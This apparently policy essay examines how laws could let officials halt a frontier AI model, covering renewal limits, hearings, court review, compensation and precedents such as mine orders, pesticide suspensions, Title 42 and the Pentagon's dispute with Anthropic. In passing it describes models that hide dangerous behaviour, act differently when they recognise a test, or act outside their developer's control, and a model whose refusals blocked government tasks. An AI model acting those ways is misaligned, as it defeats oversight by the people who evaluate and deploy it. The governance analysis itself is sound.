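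The 90-day limit did not force a fresh decision in that case, because the only question at renewal was whether a serious problem still existed. The same could happen with an AI order. A frontier model will probably be able to help hackers for as long as it exists, so officials could renew the order indefinitely if they only had to find that the model still had that capability.

National emergencies have lasted even longer. President Carter declared one in 1979 over the American hostages in Iran, and presidents were still renewing it more than 45 years later, although the hostages came home in 1981. Congress had intended to prevent this with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which let simple majorities of both houses end an emergency without the president's signature. But the Supreme Court's reasoning in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) invalidated hundreds of provisions, including this one, that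 let Congress overturn executive decisions without passing a law.

Since Congress amended the act in 1985, it has had to pass a joint resolution to end an emergency. The president can veto that resolution, so ending an emergency against the president's wishes takes two-thirds of each house. In 2019 both houses voted to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, the Senate by 59 to 41. Trump vetoed the resolution and the House failed to override him. Congress did end the COVID-19 national emergency in April 2023, but President Biden signed that resolution and had already planned to end the emergency a month later.

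Congress can easily comply with *Chadha* by writing the expiry into the original law. If an emergency ends automatically after 30 days unless Congress votes to continue it, the president cannot prolong it with a veto. Senator Mike Lee's ARTICLE ONE Act of 2019 would have applied this rule to national emergencies, but Congress did not pass it.

Several states limited their governors' emergency powers after COVID-19, when governors had kept businesses closed under orders they renewed themselves. Kaiser Health News counted at least 26 states that had weakened public health powers by September 2021. Kentucky's legislature limited many of its governor's emergency orders to 30 days unless it agreed to extend them. Wisconsin law already had a 60-day limit, but Governor Tony Evers declared new emergencies over the same pandemic until the state supreme court ruled in March 2021 that he could not.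 An AI statute should explicitly bar an official whose order has expired from issuing another on the same facts.

Pennsylvania's voters went further in May 2021 and cut the limit for disaster declarations from 90 days to 21, after which the legislature must agree to any extension. Governor Tom Wolf had been renewing a state opioid emergency since January 2018, but it ended in August 2021 because legislative leaders would not extend it, even though the overdoses had not stopped. The dispute that led to the limit was about closing restaurants, so officials who stretch an emergency power for one purpose can also lose it for others that nobody had complained about.

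A legislature is probably the wrong body to extend an order against a single AI model. The company that made it and that company's competitors would lobby members, who might be in recess when the order ran out. Legislators are better placed to review how officials have used the power to issue such orders and decide every year or two whether it should continue.

### A clock for an AI order

A short first period makes sense because the evidence should improve quickly once a model has stopped and investigators can examine it. Even a search that finds nothing lowers the probability that the model is dangerous. Suppose officials initially think there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and investigators with full access have a 50% chance each week of confirming a real danger. If they find nothing in the first week, the probability falls to about 5%. If they find nothing in the second week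 either, it falls to 2.7%, which is below the 3% at which a halt was worthwhile in the $20 billion example.

If the model hides its behavior well, investigators might have only a 20% chance of finding it each week, and the probability that the model is dangerous would take six weeks of finding nothing to fall below 3%. So a first order of about two weeks, renewable for perhaps 30 days at a time, seems reasonable. The 45 days reported for a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act are rather long for a model that hospitals and banks use, but fine for one that only its developer is running. Days on which the developer withholds access should not count toward the time limit, since investigators can't find a danger they aren't able to look for.

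The burden of proof should rise at each renewal. Credible evidence of a grave danger could be enough for the first two weeks. To renew the order, officials should have to show that the danger is probably real, using something they have learned since the first order. After about three months, they should need strong evidence and the support of the expert panel, because by then they have had time to start an ordinary procedure. But the United States has no such federal procedure for withdrawing a frontier model, so officials facing a lasting danger would have to keep renewing the emergency order, much as Health Secretaries did with opioids.

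The strongest objection to a rising burden of proof is that it favors the most deceptive models. A model that behaves perfectly under examination would return to service because nobody could prove anything against it. With a short time limit, a developer may also do better by waiting than by cooperating. One answer is for an expired order to be replaced by a milder one instead of ending outright. A full shutdown might become a limit on certain functions for another month, with daily reporting, before lapsing. Each milder step needs its own end date, or models will accumulate at the intermediate, or amber, level, as Wenham and colleagues predict.

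An order should also state from the start how the company can get it lifted. Anthropic says it could not tell this from the June letter, and the Kill Switch Act would not require orders to include it. A better order would identify the fault, describe the test that would show it was fixed, name who runs the test, and give officials a few days to answer the company's request to lift the order.

The test needs careful wording. No developer can meet a condition of "no jailbreaks", but a developer given a list of 50 forbidden prompts can comply overnight by blocking just those prompts. For a dangerous hacking ability, a fairer condition might be that independent testers, given a week and full access, can't get more help from the model than from models already on sale.

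For a model that acted outside its developer's control, a verified fix may not exist yet, because good behavior in a test proves little if the model can recognize that it is being tested. The company could then earn a partial release by containing the model with fewer permissions, no unsupervised internet access, and monitoring that outsiders have tried and failed to bypass.

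## Acting before a hearing, and the right to appeal

A company that receives an emergency order will usually want a judge to review it. The law can make the company obey first and challenge the order afterwards, in which case a government mistake deprives the developer and its customers of the model for a while. Alternatively, the law can require the government to persuade a judge before anything stops, which leaves the public exposed to any real hazard until the judge rules.

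Whether to halt a model before a judge rules depends mostly on how likely the harm is to occur while the judge decides. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a halt costs $15 million a day and a ruling takes two days, so halting immediately costs $30 million more than waiting. Suppose also that the model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, that the harm would be $20 billion, and that a halt would prevent half of it. If q is the chance that a dangerous model causes the harm during those two days, halting immediately prevents an expected 0.10 × q × $20 billion × 0.5, or q × $1 billion, in harm. Halting immediately is therefore better if q is above 3%.

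A faster judge reduces the harm from waiting for a hearing and the harm from halting a system before one by about the same proportion. The better rule therefore stays the same, but choosing the wrong one does much less harm.

### What the Constitution requires

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take property without "due process of law", and the Fourteenth applies the same rule to the states. Neither specifies whether the hearing must come before the taking. The leading case on that question is *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). The government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after reviewing his file, and he argued that it owed him a hearing first. The Supreme Court disagreed, and told judges to weigh three factors in such cases:

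- the private interest that the government's action affects
- the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how much an extra safeguard would reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost and burden of the extra safeguard

Long before that, the Court had allowed officials to act before a hearing in emergencies. In 1908 it let Chicago's inspectors seize rotten poultry from a cold store without a prior hearing. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), it upheld a statute that allowed immediate closures of surface mines and gave operators who asked for temporary relief an answer within five days. But the review has to be prompt. *Barry v. Barchi* (1979) concerned a harness racing trainer whom New York had suspended after one of his horses failed a drug test. The Court allowed the suspension before a full hearing but found the law unconstitutional because it did not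 ensure a quick hearing afterwards.

The private interest at stake in a model shutdown is large. A frontier developer can lose a lot of revenue in a week, and customers who move to a competitor may not come back. Hospitals and banks that depend on the model would suffer too, but they probably have no constitutional right to a hearing. In 1980 the Court held that nursing home residents had no such right when the government withdrew its approval of the home, because the action affected them only indirectly. If legislators want a judge to hear from a developer's customers, they will have to write that into the statute.

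The risk of a mistake is also high in the first hours, and an agency could reduce it by telling the company what the evidence is and giving it a few hours to reply. In June, for example, Anthropic named GPT-5.5 as another model with the same flaw as Fable 5 (Siddiqui, *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI*, 2026). Government testers could probably have checked that in an afternoon by trying the same technique on GPT-5.5. Hearing from the company first would be very useful in most cases, and an agency should be able to skip this step only if the harm could occur in those hours or if warning the company would increase the danger.

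The government's interest is strongest when the harm is severe, fast and irreversible. A statute that lets officials halt a model immediately on credible evidence and guarantees a hearing within days would very likely pass the *Mathews* test, but one that offered no review for months probably would not. The test sets only a minimum, and Congress has often given companies more protection than the test requires.

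### Why a mine is easier to close than a factory

Under section 107 of the Mine Act of 1977, a federal inspector who finds an imminent danger must order everyone out of the affected part of the mine, except the people needed to remove the danger. A danger is imminent if it could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm before anyone can remove it. The order takes effect at once and lasts until an inspector finds that the danger is gone. The operator has 30 days to ask an independent review commission to cancel the order.

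An inspector who finds the same danger in a factory cannot close any part of it. Under Section 13 of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, the Secretary of Labor must ask a federal district court to restrain the danger. The inspector can only tell the workers and the employer about it and recommend that the Secretary go to court. A judge can issue a temporary order without hearing from the employer, but that order lasts no more than five days.

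The two laws differ mainly for political reasons. Congress gave federal inspectors the power to close dangerous coal mines in 1952, after a series of disasters that each killed many miners. In 1970 it considered giving workplace inspectors a similar power, but dropped the idea after opponents objected to letting an official shut a plant without a judge's approval.

Mine inspectors typically issue hundreds of imminent danger orders a year. Operators have difficulty overturning them, because the commission upholds an order unless the inspector abused his discretion. It took that approach from a federal appeals court, which reasoned in 1975 that an inspector responsible for miners' lives can't wait for certainty. The Labor Department rarely needs to sue under section 13, because most employers fix the danger or move workers away once an inspector has told everyone about it. The threat of a lawsuit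 therefore achieves much of what an order would, at least when the employer can see the hazard too.

An order against a frontier model would be far more disruptive than most mine orders, which often cover one machine or one tunnel and end within a shift or two. It would be unwise to give a single AI inspector a mine inspector's power over a model with hundreds of millions of users. But mine orders are a good precedent for test runs inside a developer's laboratory. An inspector who could stop one run for 24 hours would have been useful at OpenAI in early July, and a mistaken order would have done little harm.

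### Products, pesticides and drugs

The Consumer Product Safety Commission has to sue to have a product declared "imminently hazardous." Under Section 12 of the Consumer Product Safety Act, a district court can make that declaration and order a recall, a refund or some other remedy. The commission has seldom used this power, and the results have been slow. In 1977 it sued the makers of aluminum house wiring, which it considered a fire risk, and in 1979 judges were still deciding whether the wiring counted as a consumer product.

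The commission's best-known section 12 case concerned all-terrain vehicles, which had been involved in hundreds of deaths. The commission voted in December 1986 to seek court action, but the Justice Department did not file the case until the end of December 1987. That day it also filed a settlement in which manufacturers agreed to stop selling three-wheeled models, and a judge approved the final version four months later. Because most of the delay came before any judge was involved, a court-first law for AI should let the agency's own lawyers file the case and should set a deadline for filing.

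Section 6(c) of the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA) gives the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) two procedures for suspending a pesticide. Ordinarily, the EPA must notify the manufacturer and offer an expedited hearing before the suspension begins. In 1975 this process took about five months for heptachlor and chlordane. If the EPA finds an emergency that leaves no time for a hearing, it can suspend the pesticide before holding one.

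The EPA has used the emergency procedure at least four times. The first was in 1979, against the weedkillers 2,4,5-T and silvex. Dow Chemical sued, and a federal judge in Michigan upheld the suspension, although he wrote that he would not have ordered it himself on the same information. The EPA then used the procedure against the soil fumigant ethylene dibromide in 1983 and the weedkiller dinoseb in 1986. A judge in Oregon let some growers in the Northwest keep using dinoseb for a time.

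The fourth use came on 6 August 2024, nearly 40 years later, against the weedkiller DCPA. The EPA had found that exposure during pregnancy could disrupt a fetus's thyroid hormones, which can lead to low birth weight and impaired brain development. The manufacturer, AMVAC, did not fight the order and gave up its remaining registrations within weeks. But the EPA had asked for the thyroid study in 2013, received it in August 2022 and published its assessment in May 2023. It could legally act within a day, yet it took two years after receiving the study. The power to issue an order before a hearing removes the wait for a judge, but that wait did not cause the delay in this case.

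Drug law has the most restrictive power to act before a hearing. The Secretary of Health and Human Services can immediately suspend approval of a drug that poses an imminent hazard, but must then offer the company an expedited hearing. The statute forbids the Secretary to delegate this decision, even to the head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Secretaries have used the power once. In July 1977, Joseph Califano suspended phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal build-up of acid in the blood, about three months after a consumer group petitioned for it. He gave doctors about three more months to switch patients to other treatments. Some doctors sued to keep the drug, but a federal judge refused to block the suspension, and the FDA made the withdrawal permanent in November 1978.

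| Power | Who can stop the activity | Record | Challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine Act, section 107 | Inspector | Typically hundreds of orders a year | Order stands unless the inspector abused his discretion |
| Workplace safety, section 13 | Judge | Rare, because most employers comply first | Few rulings |
| Consumer products, section 12 | Judge | Seldom used; a year from vote to lawsuit over all-terrain vehicles | That case settled |
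| Pesticides, section 6(c), emergency procedure | EPA | At least four occasions, 1979 to 2024 | Upheld in 1979; partly relaxed for dinoseb; none over DCPA |
| Drugs, imminent hazard | Health Secretary in person | Once, in 1977 | Judge refused to block it |

Officials used these powers more often when a lower-ranking person could exercise them and each use did less damage. The drug power has probably gone unused partly because companies usually withdraw a drug when the FDA presses them. Even so, a decision reserved for a cabinet secretary has to compete with the secretary's other work. An AI law could require the Secretary's signature for a full shutdown and let a senior official order milder steps.

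### Court first: Anthropic's case

Anthropic's draft federal bill would leave the decision to a judge, and the company has urged California to do the same. In a letter dated 15 October, it proposed that independent evaluators report serious risks to the state's attorney general, who could then ask a court to pause a model (Stanciuc, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block*, 2026). The order could cover the model's release, internal use and further development. OpenAI also wrote to the governor, supporting shutdown controls but not court orders to block risky models.

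The best argument for requiring a court's approval first is that officials may misuse a power to halt one company's product. In August a federal judge found that the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk to punish it for public criticism, not because of a credible threat, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. A judge whom the president can't dismiss is a better check on that motive than an appeal to the same department. Going to court also forces officials to write down their evidence before they act. Developers may report problems more readily if a report can't lead to a shutdown the same evening without a judge's approval.

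Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the draft by comparing it with how the government handles urgent workplace and chemical dangers. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his statement. The workplace comparison is accurate, but the chemical one is only half right, because the EPA has to sue over an imminently hazardous industrial chemical but can suspend a pesticide by itself. Cimino also said that the draft would not replace the government's national security powers or export controls. If so, it would protect Anthropic less than it appears to, since Commerce could still send another letter like the one in June.

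The draft also does much more than require a judge's approval. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. It would have to consider the harm a halt would cause to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model running. In the formula p × L × r > C, the judge would have to consider C but could ignore L. This omission is easy to fix, and Cimino has acknowledged that the bar can't be so high that nobody ever uses the power.

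### Order first: California's case

Under California's proposed shutdown power, a company would have to comply with an order before contesting it. The summary from the Governor of California does not describe the review process, but the state's general administrative law offers a starting point. An agency that has adopted rules for emergency decisions can act immediately and must then begin a proceeding within ten days. That wait is acceptable for a suspended business licence but too long for a model that hospitals use.

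The best argument for letting the government act before a hearing is that it often can't prove its case until it has stopped the model and examined it, because the developer holds the logs and the weights. If officials had to go to court first, they would have to persuade a judge using whatever the developer or its evaluator had already told them, and a developer would benefit from having told them little. Mowshowitz similarly notes that the evaluator the company picked may be the government's only source inside the company.

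Mowshowitz also objects to the workplace comparison because a frontier AI mistake could be irreversible, unlike most factory accidents. He thinks orders already come before hearings in practice, as the June letter showed, and that a formal procedure letting the company quickly challenge an order would be better than another improvised one. The letter supports him, but it also shows how thin the evidence behind an order can be when nobody outside the department has to see it.

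A temporary restraining order narrows the gap between the two rules. Under the ordinary federal rules, a judge can grant one within hours, without hearing the other side, if waiting would cause immediate and irreparable injury. It lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once. Mowshowitz describes the workplace version as issuing the order first "with a fig leaf". That slightly understates the protection, because an official must still swear to the facts and a judge can still refuse. But a judge who hears only one side of a technical case at short notice will probably approve most requests.

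FIFRA's two procedures offer the best template. A court hearing could normally come before an order, with the government allowed to act first when whoever declares the emergency states in writing why serious harm could occur before a judge can rule. The government should then have to go to court itself within 72 hours, and the order should lapse if it doesn't. The judge would have a week to decide whether credible evidence supports the order. This fits within a first order of about two weeks, and a small developer wouldn't have to find lawyers to get a hearing. If only the developer is running the model, the order could stand for longer before a hearing.

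### Which court, and how soon

The AI Kill Switch Act would send challenges straight to a federal appeals court, which reviews the record that an agency has compiled. That works well after a long proceeding, but an emergency order issued overnight has almost no record. The first review should go to a district judge, who can hear witnesses, order the company to hand over logs and ask the government's testers how they got their results. Sending every case to the district court in Washington would let a few judges build experience and would stop companies from picking a friendlier court.

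The order should stay in force while the challenge proceeds, unless the judge pauses it. Courts already decide whether to pause orders by considering whether the challenger is likely to win, whether it faces irreparable harm without a pause, how a pause would affect others, and where the public interest lies. A law that barred judges from pausing an order would save little time and would be much more vulnerable under *Mathews*. A better law would let a judge replace a shutdown with a milder step, such as disabling one capability, until the full hearing.

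When a company later fixes the fault and asks the agency to lift the order, the company should be able to go to court if the agency does not answer within a few days. There should be some limit on repeat requests that contain nothing new.

### Evidence the company may not see

Officials may learn of a danger from a spy or a wiretap and be unable to publish the details. The closest precedent is *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), which arose after President Obama ordered a Chinese-owned company to give up wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. The federal appeals court in Washington applied the *Mathews* factors and held that the company should have received notice, access to the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it. The court did not require the government to disclose classified evidence. Its ruling came almost two years after the order,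 and a ruling that late would be useless in a case about an AI model.

An AI law could require an unclassified summary of the evidence within 24 hours, and let lawyers with security clearances see the rest on the company's behalf. Some evidence may be too sensitive even for them, and the judge can read that alone. But a judge should be reluctant to base a ruling on evidence that the company's side has had no chance to answer. In January 2025, when the Supreme Court upheld the law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban, it declined to consider classified material that the government had kept from the company.

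With trade secrets, it is the company that wants to keep information from outsiders. Courts routinely handle this with protective orders that limit who can read a document and what they can do with it. It is harder to find experts who can understand a developer's training methods but have never worked for a competitor. A blanket claim of secrecy should not delay the case. If a developer refuses to show logs that would settle a question, the judge should be free to assume that the logs support the government's case.

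### Judges who are not engineers

Federal judges can appoint their own expert witnesses, but they rarely do, and finding a suitable one can take weeks. The court could keep a roster of experts who already have security clearances and have passed checks for conflicts of interest. One of them could sit with the judge from the first hearing to explain the evidence and suggest questions. This would happen in front of both parties so that either could object. The judge would also have the expert panel's written estimates as a starting point.

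Judges have long disagreed about how closely they should examine the science behind an agency's decision. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), a case about lead in gasoline, Judge David Bazelon wrote that scientific review by "technically illiterate" judges was unreliable, and that courts should concentrate on whether the agency followed a sound procedure. His colleague Harold Leventhal thought judges had to learn enough to tell whether the agency's reasoning made sense. Bazelon's approach is more realistic for a first AI order, because nobody can master a frontier model in a week, but judges should have time to follow Leventhal's when the order comes up for renewal.

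How much a judge should defer to the agency also depends on the question in dispute. Until 2024, federal courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, which requires judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. A judge would therefore have to decide what the Kill Switch Act means by "structured testing", perhaps while the model was still running. Congress can avoid that by defining such terms, or by expressly authorizing the Secretary to define them within stated limits.

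Judges still defer to agencies on facts after *Loper Bright*. They ask whether an agency's factual conclusions are reasonable, and they have been especially reluctant to second-guess scientific predictions. In the 1979 weedkiller ruling, that deference led the judge to uphold an order he would not have issued. Under Anthropic's "without deference" standard, he could have followed his own view. A sensible compromise is for judges to defer on the first order, when speed matters most and the order is short, and to weigh the evidence independently at each renewal.

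### When a company claims free speech

A developer may argue that a model's answers are speech and that a shutdown is a prior restraint, meaning a restriction imposed before the speech occurs. Users could also claim a right to receive the answers. The law is unsettled. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, was not prepared to hold at that stage that a chatbot's output was speech, but other courts may disagree.

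Two older Supreme Court cases suggest that a judge might treat an order based on a model's actions differently from one based on its answers. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Court let New York close an adult bookstore because people were using it for prostitution, and the closure had nothing to do with the books. An order against a model that breaks into computers looks similar. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a state board had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Court required the board to go to court promptly, prove its case there and keep any restraint before the ruling brief. An order aimed at the content of a model's answers would be closer to *Freedman*.

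A recipe for a biological weapon is the difficult case because the information itself is dangerous. In March 1979 the government sought a restraining order against The Progressive over an article about how hydrogen bombs work, and a judge granted it within about a day. The government dropped the case in September after other publications had printed similar information, so the courts never settled whether the restraint was lawful. A law that required the government to go to court within 72 hours and carry the burden of proof would satisfy most of what *Freedman* requires, however judges eventually classify a model's output.

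### Who pays for a mistake

American law rarely compensates a business for a mistaken safety order. In March 1989, after an anonymous threat, the FDA reported finding cyanide in two Chilean grapes and kept Chilean fruit off the American market for several days. Growers and importers sued, claiming that they had lost more than $200 million and that the laboratory had made mistakes. In 1995 a federal appeals court dismissed their case because the government is immune from damages claims over officials' policy judgments. If the government halted an AI model, a constitutional claim by its developer that the government had "taken" its property would probably fail too, at least if the halt was short and reasonable.

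Requiring the government to go to court first would not by itself ensure compensation for losses from a mistaken order. A private party seeking a temporary order must normally put up money to cover the other side's losses if the order proves wrong, but the federal rules exempt the government.

A false alarm protects nobody, and it seems unfair for one company and its customers to bear the whole cost of the public's caution. That is a reason for the government to pay, but a large bill would make officials hesitate to act. Under US pesticide law, for example, the EPA once had to pay for stocks of pesticides that it had suspended and then banned, and the cost threatened its budget. Congress narrowed those payments in 1988, though farmers left with unusable stock can still claim from a general government fund.

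A limited compensation scheme would avoid most of the problem. It would pay only if a court found that the agency had no credible evidence when it acted, and the money would come from a general fund so that the agency lost nothing. An order that was reasonable at the time but later proved unnecessary would bring no payment. The scheme could cover the direct costs of switching to another model but not lost profits, which are hard to measure and easy to inflate. Hospitals and small businesses should be paid first, because they had no part in the dispute.

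If the order was justified, the developer should pay its customers' switching costs. Mine law has a limited version of this rule. When an order closes a mine, the operator must pay the miners for the rest of their shift, even if the order is later overturned.

### Challenging a refusal to act

Only the company can bring the appeals described so far. Someone who thinks a model is dangerous may also want to challenge an official who leaves it running, but ordinary American law makes that very hard. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing execution asked the FDA to act against the drugs used for lethal injection. The Supreme Court held that judges generally can't review an agency's decision not to enforce the law unless the statute gives them a standard to apply.

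Congress has sometimes provided a right to challenge an official's failure to act. The 1970 railway statute, for example, lets an endangered worker sue to compel an emergency order. The workplace safety law of the same year has a similar clause, which workers at a Pennsylvania meatpacking plant tried to use in 2020, saying that crowded production lines were exposing them to COVID-19. The district judge dismissed the case in 2021 because workers could sue only if an inspector had recommended court action and the Secretary of Labor had refused it, and no inspector had. Under that ruling the right is of little use, since an inspector can block a suit by making no recommendation. An appeals court upheld the dismissal on other grounds in 2023, long after the danger the workers complained of had changed.

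A petition that the official must answer works better. The consumer group that petitioned Califano to suspend phenformin succeeded in about three months. In 1979 he refused a similar request to suspend the painkiller propoxyphene, and the drug stayed on the American market until 2010. In 1970 the federal appeals court in Washington held that the government's failure to answer a request to suspend the insecticide DDT amounted to a refusal, which a court could review.

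For AI, the right to petition should go to those likely to have evidence: registered evaluators, employees of the developer, state attorneys general and companies that an AI system has attacked. Letting everyone petition would encourage competitors to file against each other's new models. The official would have to issue an order or refuse in writing within a few days, and a judge could enforce that deadline. The judge could also send a refusal back if the official had ignored important evidence, but should not be able to order a shutdown that no responsible official had chosen.

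## Political pressure and misuse

Officials can withhold a declaration to please someone, make one as a pretext for a policy that has little to do with the danger, or aim one at an opponent. It is hard to guard against all of these at once, because requiring more signatures makes it harder to declare a false emergency against a critic but also gives timid officials more excuses to leave a powerful company alone. The entrepreneur Ryoji Morii similarly told TechRound that a shutdown power invites abuse if too few people hold it and is useless in a crisis if too many do.

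### Did WHO hold back for China?

In May 2020 President Trump wrote to Tedros, citing reports that President Xi Jinping had pressed Tedros on 21 January not to declare COVID-19 an emergency. The magazine Der Spiegel had attributed a similar claim to Germany's foreign intelligence service. WHO replied that Tedros and Xi had not spoken that day and had never spoken by telephone.

The evidence that WHO flattered China is much better. Tedros met Xi in Beijing on 28 January and praised China's openness. But recordings obtained by the Associated Press show WHO officials complaining privately earlier that month that China was withholding data. Chinese government laboratories had decoded the virus's genome more than a week before anyone published it. The Associated Press concluded that WHO was praising China partly to get more information from it.

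The Independent Panel thought WHO could have declared the emergency a week earlier, and found that Chinese authorities could have acted more forcefully in January. It did not find that Tedros had waited at China's request, but it could not compel governments to hand over records, so this doesn't settle the matter. His divided committee is a simpler explanation for the delay. He declared the emergency once its members agreed, two days after meeting Xi. The evidence shows that WHO deferred to China in its statements, but not in the timing of the declaration.

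The panel still thought that Directors-General were too exposed to pressure from governments. They serve five years and can then seek a second term from the same governments whose outbreaks they judge. The panel proposed a single term of seven years, but WHO's members have kept the renewable five-year term.

### A border closed in the name of health

The border policy known as Title 42 is the clearest example of a health emergency being used for another purpose. It relied on a 1944 law that lets federal health officials bar people from entering the United States if they might bring in a dangerous communicable disease. On 20 March 2020, Robert Redfield, director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), used the law to let border agents expel people who arrived from Mexico or Canada without valid papers, usually with no chance to ask for asylum. Citizens, permanent residents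 and truck drivers could still cross.

The Associated Press reported that the CDC's own experts had refused to support the order because they saw no evidence that it would slow the virus, and that Vice President Mike Pence then told Redfield to issue it. Pence's office denied this. Anne Schuchat, then the agency's second-in-command, later told a House subcommittee that most of the evidence at the time did not support the policy. The New York Times reported that Stephen Miller, Trump's adviser on immigration, had looked into using the same law in 2019 over outbreaks of mumps and flu, which suggests that he wanted the policy before the emergency existed.

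The order had a real health argument behind it. Border stations were crowded, and in March 2020 there were no vaccines and few tests. President Biden's CDC accepted some version of that argument for more than a year, and most of the roughly 2.8 million expulsions took place under him. But by then the order had become a way to manage migration, and people who wanted it for that reason fought to keep it.

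The CDC's first Title 42 order, which allowed border officials to expel migrants on public health grounds, was for 30 days, but the policy lasted more than three years. When the CDC tried to end it in April 2022, a group of states sued, and a federal judge in Louisiana blocked the agency because it had not first asked for public comment. In November another judge struck the policy down, partly because the CDC had not properly considered less restrictive measures, but the Supreme Court kept it in place during an appeal. Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented, writing that "the current border crisis is not a COVID crisis." The policy ended in May 2023 along with the public health emergency.

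An AI order could likewise remain in force after it is no longer needed. Rival developers, or officials who want something else from the company, may defend an order long after the agency has stopped thinking it is justified. A statute should therefore let the agency lift an order immediately, without the notice and comment process that kept the CDC from lifting its order.

### Pressure to call something safe

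Politicians can also press a regulator to clear a product. On 28 March 2020, nine days after Trump began promoting the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine as a treatment for COVID-19, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized its emergency use in some hospital patients. The law required only that the drug "may be effective" and that its likely benefits outweighed its risks. The evidence was mostly laboratory work and small, weak studies.

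Rick Bright, who ran the federal agency that requested the authorization, said in a whistleblower complaint that health department leaders had wanted to distribute the drug much more widely and that the hospital-only authorization was a compromise. The department removed Bright from the post in April. The federal office that protects whistleblowers found reasonable grounds to believe the removal was retaliation. The FDA's commissioner, Stephen Hahn, denied that Trump had pressured him over any regulatory decision.

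A large British trial reported on 5 June that the drug did not reduce deaths, and the FDA revoked the authorization ten days later. White House advisers later pushed the agency to restore it, according to a House subcommittee, but the FDA did not.

One drawback of letting officials halt a model on merely credible evidence is that this kind of pressure becomes hard to detect, because a frightened official can sign the same document as an honest one. A trial of more than 4,600 patients settled the question of hydroxychloroquine within three months. No test of an AI model is yet that decisive, so an official under pressure to lift an order could probably find a favorable result to cite. This is another reason for an order to specify from the start which test will be used and who will run it.

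### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The closest AI case began as a contract dispute. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024 and had given the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but would not permit lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

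On 24 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defense work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. So he was threatening to treat the same product either as too dangerous to buy or as too important to do without. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out what followed:

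| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 February | Anthropic publicly refuses |
| 27 February | Trump tells every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products; Hegseth says no military contractor may do any business with the company |
| 2 March | Under Secretary Emil Michael, who is negotiating the contract, completes a four-page risk analysis |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk |
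| 4 March | Michael emails Anthropic that the two sides are "very close" to a deal |

The government had a serious security argument. Soldiers need to know that their tools will work, and Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks. Nobody can fully inspect a model, so a supplier that disapproved of a military operation might alter the next version in ways that testing would miss. Models sometimes behave differently when they suspect a test, which strengthens this concern. The government also argued that elected leaders, rather than a company, should decide how the military fights.

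Anthropic replied that it could not access or change a model once the military was running it, and that the department tested each new version before use. It had also offered to help the department switch to another supplier. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer argued the government could choose not to buy Claude if it did not meet the government's needs.

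### Two courts, two statutes

Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of them in different courts. One law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The other, passed in 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt or deny its use.

Judge Rita Lin in California ruled on the "adversary" law on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a hearing when no urgency justified doing so. By then the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere with a model during an operation. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque model and that Hegseth had no legal basis for telling contractors to cut all ties with Anthropic. The government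 still claimed that it could not trust Anthropic, largely because of the company's statements to the press.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit federal appeals court upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users, and that a dispute over a military operation abroad had left the department unsure whether Claude would work as needed. He found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision. In his view, the department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions about AI regulation.

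The majority held that the 2018 law does not require bad motives, so only Anthropic's conduct mattered. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant the law for "nefarious actors" who use deception. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains both readings, though CCIA, a technology trade association, had filed a brief supporting Anthropic. At the hearing in May, Henderson had called the designation a "spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

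The different wording of the two laws explains why the courts disagreed about what a supply-chain risk is, but not why they disagreed about retaliation. Lin's account of the retaliation fits the evidence better. If the department had feared sabotage, Michael probably would not have been close to a deal the morning after the designation, and a ban on unrelated private business would not have made military software any safer. The majority has the stronger argument on a narrower point, that a military may decline to depend on a tool that refuses some of its orders. Anthropic would have had a much weaker case if Hegseth had done only that.

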